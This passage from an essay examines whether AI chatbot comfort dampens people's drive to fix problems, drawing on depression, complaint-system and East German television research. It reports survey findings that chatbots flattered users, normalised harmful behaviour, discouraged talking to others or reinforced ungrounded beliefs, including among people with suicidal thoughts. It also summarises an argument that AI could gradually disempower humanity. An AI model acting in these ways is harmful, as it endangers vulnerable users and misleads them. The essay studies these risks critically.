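Severe distress can stop people from acting at all. The political scientist Ojeda has found that depression lowers political participation, so feeling worse does not always push people to act. A depressed person may have many complaints but lack the energy to attend a meeting, or doubt that it would make any difference. This fits the earlier point that low mood after repeated failure leads people to wait or give up. The diary studies measured upset about politics on ordinary days, not depression, which helps to reconcile their results with Ojeda's.

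If depression blocks action, treating it should help people act. Baranov and colleagues found that treating mothers' depression in Pakistan gave women more control over money. If treatment had only soothed them, they would have become more content with the control they already had. Control over money helps with many kinds of problems, since a woman who has it can pay a bus fare, a school fee or a lawyer without asking permission.

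In Liberia, Blattman and colleagues found that therapy combined with cash reduced crime. Part of the benefit went to other people, who became less likely to be victims. The programme also shows that an intervention can address both a person's state of mind and their circumstances, as an assistant would if it comforted the cook and then drafted her wage claim.

These two cases are strong evidence against the idea that improving someone's state of mind generally makes them passive, but weaker evidence about comforting conversation. People in therapy typically have to practise new ways of thinking and behaving, while a user doesn't have to do anything when a chatbot says "that sounds exhausting." That practice could be the main way a treatment restores someone's ability to act, with feeling better as one of the results.

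### AI support during suicidal distress

For someone with suicidal thoughts, relief can be worth having simply because it delays action. Getting through the night safely is a success even if nothing else has changed. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental-health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. About half reported having suicidal thoughts in the past year.

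Of the 107 people who said staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was a very or extremely important goal, 65 said AI helped them achieve it often or almost every time. People whose chatbots more often helped them organise their thoughts were also more likely to say they had put off acting on such urges. Some used the relief to prepare for other help, including one participant who sorted out their thoughts with AI before seeing a therapist. Most participants were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so AI usually supplemented professional care.

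Whether users contacted someone seemed to depend partly on whom the chatbot suggested. When chatbots suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer, users were more likely to report having contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support were more common, and nearly everyone who received them approved of them. However, these suggestions had no detectable link with contacting a professional.

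In the survey, 54% of participants also said a chatbot had encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. The share was 67% among those who had thought about killing themselves in the past year and 44% among the rest. People with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit from AI as others did, but relied on it more. Of the eight goals in the survey, staying safe had the largest gap between how much it mattered to people and how often AI helped with it.

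Relief might also keep some of these people from finding human help. The most common reason for using AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person. The researchers suggest that someone who always takes their distress to a chatbot has fewer chances to learn that a friend would have responded with care. About 16% said AI was their only source of support, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts. But the survey questioned people only once, about the past year, so it can't show whether AI kept anyone safe, or whether it replaced human support or helped people who had none.

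Participants ranked honesty about uncertainty and limits as the most important of seven qualities in an AI's response and emotional warmth as the least important, though they valued both. Most had encountered sycophancy, and they rejected it more firmly than any other behaviour. This seems to contradict the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people rated the flattering model highly. Perhaps people object to flattery when they recognise it, but often don't recognise it when an AI agrees with them about a quarrel.

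### When relief hinders repair and when it helps

The evidence fits a conditional account better than the claim that relief generally makes people act less or the claim that it generally makes them act more. On this account, relief makes people less likely to fix a problem when they are moderately distressed and could do something about it, and more likely to when they are so distressed that they can't act. The earlier threshold model covered only the first case, but a simple extension covers both.

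Let $x$ be a person's distress, from 0 (none) to 1 (disabling). Suppose her motive to act equals $x$ and her capacity to act equals $1-x$. Let $a$ be how far a solution is within her reach, from 0 to 1. Her chance of acting in a given month is then

$$P = a\,x\,(1-x).$$

This is the simplest formula with the right shape, and nobody has fitted it to data. In the table, $a = 1$ and relief removes 30% of distress.

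| Distress before relief | Chance of acting without relief | Chance of acting with relief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 23% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 23% |

If relief removes a share $r$ of distress, it raises the chance of acting only when

$$x > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

The dividing line is about 0.59 for 30% relief and about 0.91 for 90% relief. Very strong relief therefore promotes action only in people who are nearly disabled by distress, because in everyone else it removes too much of the motive. When $a$ is zero, as in bereavement, relief does not affect action.

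Different studies support each end of this curve. The experiments on guilt and flattery fit the lower end, where people were well enough to act but became less willing to. The work on depression fits the upper end. But these studies differ in much more than the level of distress. A short meditation is very unlike a course of therapy, and the results might differ because therapy builds people's capacity to act while simple soothing does not.

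The Clinton experiments should have shown a fall in action, because the participants were moderately upset and had plenty of ways to act, but the total effect wasn't significant. Ford and colleagues also found no sign in either experiment that the effect of reappraisal depended on how upset people were. That is only slight evidence against the curve, because they measured upset after the instruction had already reduced it, and a news clip is unlikely to have left many people too distressed to act.

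Some evidence supports the idea that control matters. Ford and colleagues cite a study in which successful reappraisal was associated with worse psychological health among people whose stress was more controllable. However, the study did not measure whether people dealt with the cause of their stress.

A direct test would need people with the same fixable problem but very different levels of distress. Researchers could recruit workers with unpaid wages, measure each worker's distress, and randomly assign half to a comforting chatbot. Two months later, they would count how many in each group had filed a claim.

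## How institutions lose complaints

A chatbot that comforts a worker with unpaid wages also affects other workers. If she doesn't file a claim, labour inspectors won't hear about her employer, and he may underpay the next person he hires. Managers and officials learn about many faults only when somebody complains or leaves, so the fourth premise has to hold for institutions as well as individuals.

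### Exit, voice and the Nigerian railways

The economist Albert Hirschman named these two signals in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). *Exit* means leaving a failing organisation for a better alternative. *Voice*, in the definition Helper quotes from the book, means any attempt "to change, rather than to escape from, an objectionable state of affairs".

Hirschman's theory began with a puzzle about Nigeria's state railway, which performed badly even though it had to compete with trucks. Competition is supposed to force a poor service to improve. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, he concluded that trucks had taken away "the most aroused and potentially most vocal customers". Lowenstein (2025) recounts that the most disgruntled freight customers moved to private truckers, and nobody clamoured for reform. Hirschman thought that lost fares did little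 to alarm the railway's managers, because the state covered the losses, but that angry customers lobbying the government might have alarmed them.

Relief adds a third response, in which people stay and stop complaining. When a shipper switched to trucks, the railway lost his money, and it would have noticed the loss if it had not had state support. A soothed customer keeps paying, so in a company that depends on sales, relief can hide a fault better than exit does.

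Staying silent can also keep other people from learning of a reason to leave. Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues (2025) found that US banks lose uninsured deposits after consumers complain about the banks to a federal regulator that discloses the complaints. The banks respond by offering higher deposit rates. The complaints hurt the banks partly by informing other people, who can take their money elsewhere.

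### A thousand users and one complaints desk

A simple model shows how much relief it takes to hide a fault. Suppose a fault affects 1,000 users of a service, and the discomfort it causes them is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Users complain if their discomfort is above 8, so 200 complain. The managers fix the fault if they receive at least 150 complaints.

Let $r$ be the share of discomfort that relief removes and $t$ the level above which people complain. The number of complaints is then

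$$N = 1000\left(1 - \frac{t}{10(1-r)}\right).$$

With 10% relief, only people who started above about 8.9 still feel more than 8. Complaints fall to about 111, and the managers do nothing. Relief of 6% would have been enough to stop them from acting.

AI can also make complaining easier, for instance by drafting the letter. Suppose this lowers the level at which people complain from 8 to 6.

| What AI does | Complaints | Do the managers act? |
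|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | Yes |
| Removes 10% of discomfort | 111 | No |
| Makes complaining easier | 400 | Yes |
| Both | 333 | Yes |
| Makes complaining easier and removes 30% of discomfort | 143 | No |

Exit and relief silence different people. The railway's angriest customers left for the trucks. Equal relief for everyone instead silences those who were only just angry enough to complain, while the worst-off still write in. The 111 letters will therefore include a higher proportion of serious cases than before, and a manager who reads them instead of counting them may still see that something is badly wrong.

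The model also assumes that everyone receives the comfort. If only half of the users do, the desk gets about 156 complaints and the managers still act. In the Pew survey described earlier, 10% of US adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice. If the fault affected these people no more than anyone else, 180 complaints would remain even if comfort stopped all of them from complaining. At that level of use, comfort would hide a fault only if complaints were already close to the number that prompts action, or if the people affected confided in chatbots far more than most people do.

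### Complaints written with AI

There is much more evidence that AI makes complaining easier than there is that it keeps people from complaining. The best data come from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that forwards complaints to banks, lenders and credit bureaus and publishes how the companies respond. The agency calls refunds and corrections "relief", but "redress" is clearer here.

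In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) ran detection software on 1,134,512 of these complaints. The share likely written with AI rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT's release to 9.8% in March 2024. It rose first in areas where more residents spoke a language other than English at home, which suggests that AI helped people who found it hard to write a complaint in English.

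Companies gave redress for 49.3% of the complaints likely written with AI and 39.9% of those likely written without it. People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers used local internet access and the share of non-English speakers to estimate the effect of AI itself. Both predicted AI use, and neither predicted redress before ChatGPT existed. They estimated that using AI raised the chance of redress by 6.9 percentage points. The researchers also asked 1,010 people to act as complaint handlers. These participants were more inclined to offer compensation when ChatGPT had polished a complaint without changing its facts, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.17 when the two versions were equally long.

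Complaints are also rising elsewhere. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% in a year. The office believes this is partly because AI tools suggest the Ombudsman to people who ask for help. The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* (2026) reports that the Fair Work Commission, which hears disputes like the worker's, received almost as many cases in ten months as in all of its previous record year. Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system* (2026) reports that financial complaints in the first quarter of 2026 were 23% higher than a year earlier.

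The offices can't measure how much of this growth is due to AI, and complaints to several of them were growing anyway. Still, the fourth premise predicts that complaints would fall. Chatbots may be soothing some people who would otherwise complain, but they seem to be helping a larger number to complain.

### Fixing faults or discounting complaints

A complaint is useful only if somebody acts on it. Writing one used to take effort, so a complaint was a sign that the problem was serious. In the model, the average complainant's problem rates 9 out of 10 in severity without AI, and about 8.3 when AI makes problems easier to bear and complaints easier to write. Managers would be justified in taking each complaint slightly less seriously. But if they counted each of the 333 complaints as less than 45% of an old one, the total would fall below 150 and they would not fix the fault.

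Many offices say AI has made complaints more numerous and harder to deal with. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimates from a small sample that AI contributed to up to 35% of people's responses to its initial assessments. It finds that AI helps some people organise their case or overcome a language barrier. But it has also received submissions that cite laws and past decisions that don't exist, and professional representatives have sent about 200 pages in reply to a provisional decision of six to eight pages. HSJ's *Trusts see surge in AI-generated complaints* describes similar letters to hospitals. In The Negotiator's *Consumers won’t have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman*, the UK's property ombudsman says relevant evidence has become harder to find among inaccurate or repetitive material.

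Some offices see value in these complaints. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) tells public agencies that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words, and that a clearer complaint helps the agency too. The European Ombudsman opened 492 inquiries in 2025, up 19%. Complaints rose faster, however, so it opened one inquiry for every seven complaints, down from one for every five or six.

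The CFPB offers the clearest case of discounting. According to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), complaints rose from about 352,400 in 2019 to 6.6 million in 2025, and 88% of the 2025 complaints were about credit or consumer reporting. The agency says that language models and AI agents help "bad actors" flood it with duplicate and spurious complaints, and that fraudulent complaints make it harder to spot risks in financial markets. In a separate statement, it also blames credit-repair firms and social media influencers, and says it can't rely on the complaints to show what consumers experience. It has added identity checks and a notice telling people to take credit-report errors to the credit bureaus first.

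ProPublica (2026) examined how the three big US credit bureaus responded to complaints. Experian gave redress in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate roughly halved by October 2025, while Equifax's showed no similar decline. The bureaus say that many complaints are illegitimate, but all three face the same surge in complaints. One difference is that Equifax had settled with the CFPB in January 2025 and agreed to reform how it handles disputes. The new administration then cut back the agency, which dropped a lawsuit against TransUnion.

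Credit bureaus could also discount complaints before ChatGPT existed. An earlier CFPB analysis found that the three bureaus' combined rate of reported redress fell from nearly 25% of the complaints it covered in 2019 to under 2% in 2021. The rate then rose as the agency put pressure on them. So AI-written complaints may give companies a better excuse to ignore people, but regulatory pressure seems to matter more. The comparison is limited because it covers only three companies, which the CFPB says defined redress differently. By the agency's count, the number of complaints the three closed with a correction or other non-monetary redress rose from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025.

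A filter meant to stop false complaints can easily stop true ones. ProPublica describes an accountant, Rebecca Sheppard, whose credit report included her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. She sent the credit bureaus a letter from the loan's account manager saying that she wasn't responsible for it. TransUnion answered with a postcard saying it believed the request hadn't come from her.

Companies may increasingly use AI to read complaints as well. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two AI systems rewrite consumer complaints in styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. Those two systems and a third then decided what each consumer should get. The systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to changes in relevant facts than to changes in style. This suggests polished writing might help less with an AI reader than with the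 human readers in the study by Shin and colleagues. But two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, so some people would win or lose by chance.

These figures don't measure whether companies fixed the underlying faults. A bank can refund one customer who writes a good letter and keep charging everyone else the same wrong fee. Regulators look for such patterns across many complaints, and the Consumer Federation of America (2026) calls the CFPB's complaint system an early warning for state officials. AI could therefore help more people get their money back while making the pattern harder for regulators to see.

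### West German television in East Germany

The best evidence that comfort can reduce discontent across a whole society predates chatbots. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) tested the belief, held by many scholars and politicians, that Western broadcasts had weakened communism by showing people a freer and richer life. It studied East Germany, where most people could watch West German television but most of those around Dresden couldn't, because of the terrain and the distance from the transmitters.

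The study used a once-classified survey of 3,564 East Germans, mostly teenagers and young adults, from November 1988 to February 1989. An East German research institute handed out unmarked questionnaires to groups and collected them in a sealed urn, so that people would feel safer answering honestly. In the Dresden district, 64% of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the other seven districts.

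People who watched and people who didn't were about equally supportive of the regime. That comparison is misleading if people who disliked the regime were keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared the districts instead. In its simplest form, their estimate is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{S_1 - S_0}{V_1 - V_0},$$

where $S$ is average support for the regime and $V$ is the share of people who watched. The subscript 1 stands for districts with reception and 0 for Dresden. If support were 0.13 points higher where people had reception, and reception led an extra 62% of people to watch, the effect on those people would be about 0.21 points.

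After adjusting for age, sex, parents' occupations and other characteristics, the researchers found that watching raised support by 0.19 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale, or 11% to 15% of the average score. The questions were about whether people believed in Marxism-Leninism, felt attached to East Germany and agreed with how the state used its power.

Kern and Hainmueller considered two explanations. West German programmes might have put viewers off capitalism by showing unemployment and crime, or they might have entertained people and made life under communism easier to bear. Viewers felt slightly less attached to West Germany, but the difference wasn't quite statistically significant. They were also more satisfied with their options for recreation, by a statistically significant 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The researchers therefore favour escapism as the main explanation.

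Applications to leave East Germany fit the same pattern. Applicants risked losing their jobs or being prosecuted, so an application was much stronger evidence of discontent than a questionnaire answer. In the Dresden district, counties without West German television had 6.0 new applications per 1,000 residents a year between 1985 and 1988, compared with 2.8 in counties with full or partial reception.

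In the late 1980s, residents of the town of Weissenberg put up an illegal satellite dish. The mayor and local party officials asked the state to let it stay, because people were "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country. The officials had reason to exaggerate, since they wanted to keep the dish. But the party leadership did remove almost all restrictions on private satellite dishes in August 1988.

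The method depends on Dresden being otherwise similar to the rest of the country. Kern and Hainmueller found no sign that its living conditions or its votes in the 1946 elections were unusual. They found similar effects in a 1984 survey and when they replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a northern town that mostly lacked reception.

This is good evidence that entertainment can lower discontent with problems it doesn't solve. Television did partly solve one problem, having little to do in the evening, so this isn't a pure case of relief. But it didn't change the queues, the travel ban or the secret police.

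Later research complicates the original result. *Can Television Reduce Xenophobia?* (Hornuf, Rieger and Hartmann, 2019) summarises several studies that use the same gaps in reception. Crabtree and colleagues found no evidence that West German television affected protests in 1989. If the programmes had pacified people politically, we would expect less protest where people could watch them. Hyll and Schneider found that viewers had higher material aspirations, which should have made them harder to satisfy. Hornuf and colleagues themselves found that areas with reception voted less for far-right parties between 1994 and 2017. Either West German television changed much more than people's contentment, or the areas without it differed in other ways, which would also weaken the original result.

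The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, about nine months after the survey ended, despite the regime's higher support among viewers. Hirschman later argued that exit and voice had reinforced each other that year, because seeing so many people leave moved others to protest. The East German case supports one part of the fourth premise, since people who had a comfort were more content and less likely to try to leave, but it doesn't show that they protested less when protest became possible.

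### Being informed and being protected

Kern and Hainmueller cite a 1948 essay by the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton, who proposed that mass media could narcotise the public. They had mainly news in mind. Someone spends the evening reading and listening to reports about a social problem, learns a great deal, and mistakes knowing about the problem for doing something about it. This differs from escapism because the person's attention stays on the problem. A chatbot could have the same effect without soothing anyone. The worker might spend an hour learning about employment law and go to bed feeling that she had dealt with her manager.

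In *Shopping Our Way to Safety* (2007), the sociologist Andrew Szasz makes a related argument about people who buy bottled water, filters and organic food because they fear pollution. They feel protected, so they have less reason to demand clean water for everyone. Szasz calls this political anaesthesia. The purchase is partly a form of exit, because the buyer no longer depends on the tap. As on the Nigerian railways, the people who leave may be those whose complaints would have counted most, since well-off households can most easily afford the alternative.

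The weak point is that we don't know what these buyers would have done without a filter. Some people buy one because they already care about water quality, and they may also sign the petition. To show that filters have an anaesthetic effect, researchers would need evidence that the same people became less active after buying one. Ford and colleagues had a similar problem when studying politics. Calmer people were less politically active in their surveys, but not in their experiments.

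### Small remedies and support for large ones

Experiments on climate policy test this more directly. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein told some people about a policy that would enrol households in green energy unless they opted out. This is a *nudge*, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. People who learned about the nudge were less supportive of a carbon tax, which would cost them more but reduce emissions further.

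The researchers attribute this to the false hope that the problem could be solved cheaply. When the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve and played down the cost of the tax, support for the tax no longer fell. So the cause was apparently a mistaken belief, which information could correct. That is encouraging for AI assistance, because a chatbot could tell the worker that a breathing exercise may help her sleep but won't get her shifts back. But it also means the study is weaker evidence about relief, which can reduce a person's motive to fix a problem even if she knows exactly what remains unsolved.

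In *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022), Nick Chater and George Loewenstein distinguish policies that try to change individual behaviour from policies that change the system of rules and incentives people act under. They argue that behavioural scientists, themselves included, have concentrated too much on individuals, and that companies encourage this because it distracts from regulation. One of their examples is the oil company BP, which promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

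Other researchers replied that the two kinds of policy often work together. Someone who insulates her house may become more interested in building standards, and a government can use a nudge while it gathers support for a tax. Cass Sunstein compared the criticism to the objections to reform that Hirschman had catalogued in another book, such as the claim that a reform will endanger something more valuable. That comparison doesn't show that the criticism is wrong. The carbon-tax experiments found a drop in stated support, but they don't show that nudges have led governments to pass fewer taxes.

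AI assistance can act on individuals or systems, depending on what the user asks for. A tenant with mould in her flat might get advice on dehumidifiers, a letter to her landlord or help organising the building's tenants. The dehumidifier advice may be the quickest to follow, but it doesn't fix the roof leak causing mould in every flat.

### Waiting lists and angry callers

Some health services in England have offered the chatbot Wysa to people who are waiting for talking therapy. The comfort it provides is valuable, because patients may get worse while they wait, and being more distressed won't make a therapist available. But patients who cope better may put less pressure on the service to hire therapists.

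Managers can also count the people waiting, so complaints aren't their only signal. That count stays the same when patients feel better but remain on the list, and falls when they leave. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients leave after using a chatbot, making the list 10% shorter. If all 100 have recovered, the chatbot has done some of the therapists' work, but if they have given up, the need for therapists is as great as before. A health service could find out which happened by measuring patients' symptoms when they leave and never counting access to a chatbot as treatment.

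In the other case, AI makes the complaint easier to bear for the person who hears it. In 2024, the Japanese company SoftBank announced that it was developing software to make angry callers sound calmer to call-centre staff. It changes the caller's tone but not the words. The caller feels no better, but the software spares the employee, who didn't cause the problem and usually can't fix it. Staff who endure less abuse may also think more clearly and solve more callers' problems.

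But the company may lose information about how angry its customers are. A hundred calm-sounding reports of a wrong bill are easier to put off than a hundred furious ones. Staff who can't bear the anger may also quit (exit) or tell their supervisor that the billing system is making everyone miserable (voice), and softening callers' voices would reduce both. The company could avoid much of this by keeping the original recordings and telling the managers who can fix the bills how many callers were angry and about what. Employees would still be protected from the anger.

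### Institutions that need people less

In all these cases, institutions have some reason to respond to complaints that reach them. In the essay on buffered frustration discussed earlier, Tauchnitz fears that people will stop demanding change. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people's demands may stop mattering.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence is why a strike or a mass refusal to pay taxes is powerful. If AI systems take over more of the work, institutions can neglect people with fewer consequences for themselves. Changes in one institution may also reinforce changes in another, for instance if companies that employ few people use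 their profits to influence laws. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues think it could end with humanity permanently losing control over its future.

In the complaints model, this would raise the number of complaints that managers need before they act. If they needed 1,001, they still wouldn't act even if all the users complained. At that point, neither relief nor a better-written letter would change the outcome.

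Credit bureaus are a small existing example. They sell information about consumers to lenders, and, as ProPublica points out, consumers can't opt out, so they depend on a regulator or a court to give their complaints force. When the regulator withdrew, two of the three bureaus gave far less redress even though complaints were multiplying. AI didn't create that arrangement, but the case shows how little complaints can achieve when the institution doesn't need the people making them.

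People can still have influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore depends on AI weakening votes and legal rights too, which they forecast but have not shown. If they are right, relief from AI matters mainly because it could make people comfortable enough to put off objecting until governments and companies no longer depend on them.

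## When an assistant should comfort and when it should press for a fix

The fifth premise, that the loss outweighs the comfort, can't be true or false of AI assistance as a whole, because both sides of the comparison depend on the problem. The earlier inequality for this premise also left out the cost of repair, which is often why people put it off. Let $H$ be the harm that repair would remove from the person's own life, whether or not she feels it. Let $O$ be the harm it would remove from other people's lives, and $C$ what the repair would cost her. As before, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the chances of repair without and with relief, and $R$ is the worth of the comfort. If repair is worth its cost overall, the premise holds only when

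$$p_0 - p_1 > \frac{R}{H + O - C}.$$

The right side is the largest fall in the chance of repair that the comfort can justify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting rid of the abusive manager would spare the worker 100 units of harm and her colleagues 60. Filing a complaint would do her 40 units of harm, and a year of comfort in the evenings is worth 30 to her. The limit is then 30/120, or 25 percentage points. If the harm to her colleagues is left out, the limit rises to 30/60, or 50 points.

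A man has had a cough for two months. It has a 5% chance of coming from a disease that would do him 2,000 units of harm if untreated, so the expected harm is 100 units. The burden of seeing a doctor and having any treatment is 10 units, and a few weeks of reassurance are worth 3. His limit is therefore 3/(100 − 10), or about 3 percentage points. A chatbot could do more damage by calming him than by calming the worker, even though his fear is probably a false alarm.

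Few studies measure how much relief changes the chance that someone fixes a problem. In the experiments on flattery, one conversation about a real conflict left people 10% less willing to repair the relationship. If comfort cut a person's chance of acting by a tenth, from 50% to 45%, this 5-point loss would be well within the worker's limit but above the man's. This conversion is crude, because willingness on a questionnaire isn't a probability and a year of nightly chats may have a larger effect than one conversation. Still, I expect the premise to fail for many everyday troubles and to hold mainly where the fix is easy and delay is dangerous.

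### Four questions about a problem

No assistant can work out these quantities in the middle of a conversation, but four questions cover most of what goes into them:

1. Can anyone fix the problem, and if so, who, and at what cost?
2. Does it do more harm than the person feels?
3. Do other people bear some of the harm?
4. Would the person endorse the relief after reflection?

Urging someone to fix a problem she can't fix will mostly upset her. The worker can leave her job, but only her employer can remove the manager, so she may help her colleagues most by getting information to someone above him.

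Asking people whether they endorse the relief works only if the assistant asks early enough. As with adaptive preferences, someone may approve of a year of being soothed only because the year changed what she wants. An assistant could ask the worker at the start how she would feel if, a year from now, she were sleeping well but still in the same job. If the idea appals her, her own answer gives the assistant a reason to keep bringing up the job.

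| Problem | Can anyone fix it? | Harm beyond what the person feels | Harm to others | Would the person endorse relief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incurable pain | No | Usually little | Some, to carers | Almost certainly |
| Recent bereavement | No | Usually little | Other mourners, whom repair can't help either | Probably |
| Treatable illness | Yes, usually a doctor at modest cost | Possibly a great deal | Little, unless it spreads | Not if it delayed treatment |
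| Abusive job | Partly, at a high cost to the worker | Lost wages and a stalled career | Colleagues | Depends on whether she still acted |

When pain is incurable, the suffering is most of the harm, so relieving it does nearly as much good as a cure would. An assistant can comfort freely, but it shouldn't explain away a new or different pain as the old one, because the new pain may have a treatable cause.

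Pressing a newly bereaved man for a fix would be pointless and unkind. But a death often leaves practical problems, such as a pension to claim or a lease to end, and some have deadlines. He may also become isolated months later, when people stop visiting. An assistant can spend the first night listening and raise most of these problems in the second week or the third month.

Telling the man with the cough "it's probably nothing" would be right 19 times out of 20, but it would still be bad advice if it kept him from seeing a doctor. The assistant can tell him the odds, which may calm him, and help him book an appointment in the same reply. Depression is also treatable, but it is a harder case because distress is one of the main reasons people seek treatment, while some relief may give them the energy to seek it.

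The abusive job is the hardest of the four cases because the worker would bear the burden of a fix that also benefits other people. Urging her to resign tonight would ignore her rent. A dated log of incidents, however, takes almost no effort and keeps her options open until she has a witness or another job offer.

Many problems can be fixed only in part. A woman caring for a father with dementia can't cure him, but she may be exhausted because nobody has told her she could get a weekend off. *Words are not enough* (Vafafar, Joel-Edgar and colleagues, 2026) found that caregivers valued emotional support from chatbots and wanted them to listen better, though it also raises concerns about over-reliance.

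### The case for keeping some difficulty

*Against frictionless AI* (Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, 2026) defends friction, which it defines as the experience of difficulty while pursuing a goal, often with unpleasant feelings such as frustration. People who struggle to retrieve and reorganise information understand it better and remember it longer, and an AI that supplies the finished answer lets them skip that struggle. The paper cites evidence that people who use AI have trouble recalling their own work, acquire fewer skills and do worse once the AI is gone. Effort also makes people value the result more. In one study the paper cites, people wanted as much money for their own mediocre writing as for more polished writing by an AI.

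They argue that meaning rises with effort up to a point, then falls as the effort becomes overwhelming. They say their argument doesn't count against washing machines and power steering, because those machines remove *excess* friction, the tedious or insurmountable obstacles that do little for learning or meaning. In their view, AI also removes useful friction, because it targets intellectual and creative work and can take someone from a first idea to a finished product with hardly any thought.

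Most of their evidence concerns effort rather than distress. Another evening of humiliation doesn't teach the worker anything the way working through a proof teaches a student. Their argument about loneliness does concern distress, and it relies on Cacioppo's theory that loneliness works as a signal. They add that AI companions silence this signal, but the chatbot trials supported this claim only weakly.

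Their distinction can still help with problems like the worker's. Friction is useful only when the effort is part of the repair. Apologising to a friend is hard, and the apology would mean less to the friend if it took no effort. Finding the right form for a wage claim is also hard, but the cook who is owed three weeks' pay gains nothing from the search. An assistant should find her the form, and should probably leave most of the wording of an apology to the person who owes it.

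Anxiety is a clearer example of when difficulty is useful. *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency*, a paper comparing how people seek help from human communities and from AI, applies the clinical idea of a "safety behaviour", something people do to avoid what they fear. A learner who takes every question to an AI to avoid an instructor's criticism feels better at once, but she never finds out that the criticism is bearable. The relief therefore keeps her fear going, even if she badly wants to be rid of it. She would do better to rehearse the question with the AI and then ask the instructor.

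*A bridge, not a destination*, a study of YouTube comments about AI and therapy, describes commenters who compared AI with social media and feared that AI would help people just enough that they stopped looking for something better. These comments are opinions, not evidence of what people do, but they suggest that at least some users would want an assistant to take the risk seriously.

Zohar and colleagues think difficulty matters most early in life, when people are still building skills, and least for people who already have those skills or have nobody left to practise with. They say it would be cruel to deny an AI companion to an isolated 85-year-old widow. That leaves open what an assistant should do for a capable adult who is unhappy and could do something about it.

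### Using one person's distress to protect others

If an assistant withheld sympathy to keep the worker upset enough to complain, it would be using her distress for her colleagues' benefit. She came to it for help and never agreed to that.

The inequality doesn't show this problem because it adds everyone's harm together. Suppose the worker will retire soon, so that removing the manager would spare her only 20 units of harm while sparing her colleagues 140. Complaining still causes her 40 units of harm. The total gain is still 120 units, so the limit is still 25 points. But she now loses 20 units by complaining, and an assistant that kept her miserable until she did so would be sacrificing her to the others. Her colleagues' interests are a good reason to tell her that they may be suffering too, but they don't justify leaving her in distress to make her act. I don't think any plausible number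 of colleagues would make it acceptable to treat a user who has asked for comfort that way.

Advisers also misjudge what people can fix. An assistant hears one side of a story, and often doesn't know about the user's savings, her visa or what happened the last time she complained. Suppose 30% of the problems that people bring to an assistant at night are fixable, and that the assistant classifies 80% of problems of either kind correctly. Out of 100 problems, it will rightly call 24 fixable and wrongly call 14 fixable, so more than a third of the people it presses to act will be unable to fix their problem. Some of them will conclude that their trouble is their own fault.

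Both objections rule out withholding comfort as a strategy. They are much weaker against offering comfort along with a way to fix the problem, since nobody has to suffer longer and a user who can't act can turn down the offer.

Offering both comfort and help with a fix doesn't always work. In the earlier threshold model, 30% relief left the person with 7 units of discomfort a month, just below her threshold of 8. If the assistant also drafts her complaint and that lowers her threshold to 6, she acts. But with 60% relief she feels only 4 units, so she doesn't act even with the draft. The more an assistant comforts someone, the easier it has to make the fix, and it can't always make the fix easy enough, because some obstacles, such as a vindictive manager, remain however good the draft is.

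### Designs that combine comfort and repair

An assistant with memory could notice when a problem recurs. After the fourth evening the worker brings up her manager, it could point this out and ask whether she wants to talk about today or about how to change things. If she only wants to talk, it should wait a while before asking again, because constant prompting would annoy people who have already decided to wait.

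Once it has comforted her, the assistant could offer one small step, such as writing down what happened today while she remembers it. It could also suggest talking to someone who can do things a chatbot can't, perhaps a colleague who saw the incident or a union representative. A few weeks later it could ask what has happened since. As the wages example showed, "has your employer paid you?" is a better question than "how do you feel about it now?"

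A more ambitious design would report recurring problems in aggregate. If 40 people at one company described the same unlawful pay practice and agreed to share it, the developer could send a labour inspectorate the number of reports without any names. This would partly answer the objection about using people as alarms, because inspectors would hear about the practice even if every worker felt calm. But the dangers are serious. An employer might identify workers at a small site, and competitors might plant false reports, as some people already seem to do with complaints to regulators. A company that sells the assistant to employers would also have a reason to withhold the reports.

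Experiments in 2025 and 2026 offer evidence on parts of these designs, with some of the best support for contact with people. In the trial with first-year students, texting a peer reduced loneliness, but the supportive chatbot didn't. However, the researchers supplied the peer, and a suggestion to find one might have no effect. In the survey of people with mental-health concerns, suggestions to contact a friend or relative were associated with more such contact, but referrals to professionals weren't.

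In the flattery experiments, the more candid AI was better at encouraging people to make peace but got lower ratings, so a company that adopted it might lose customers.

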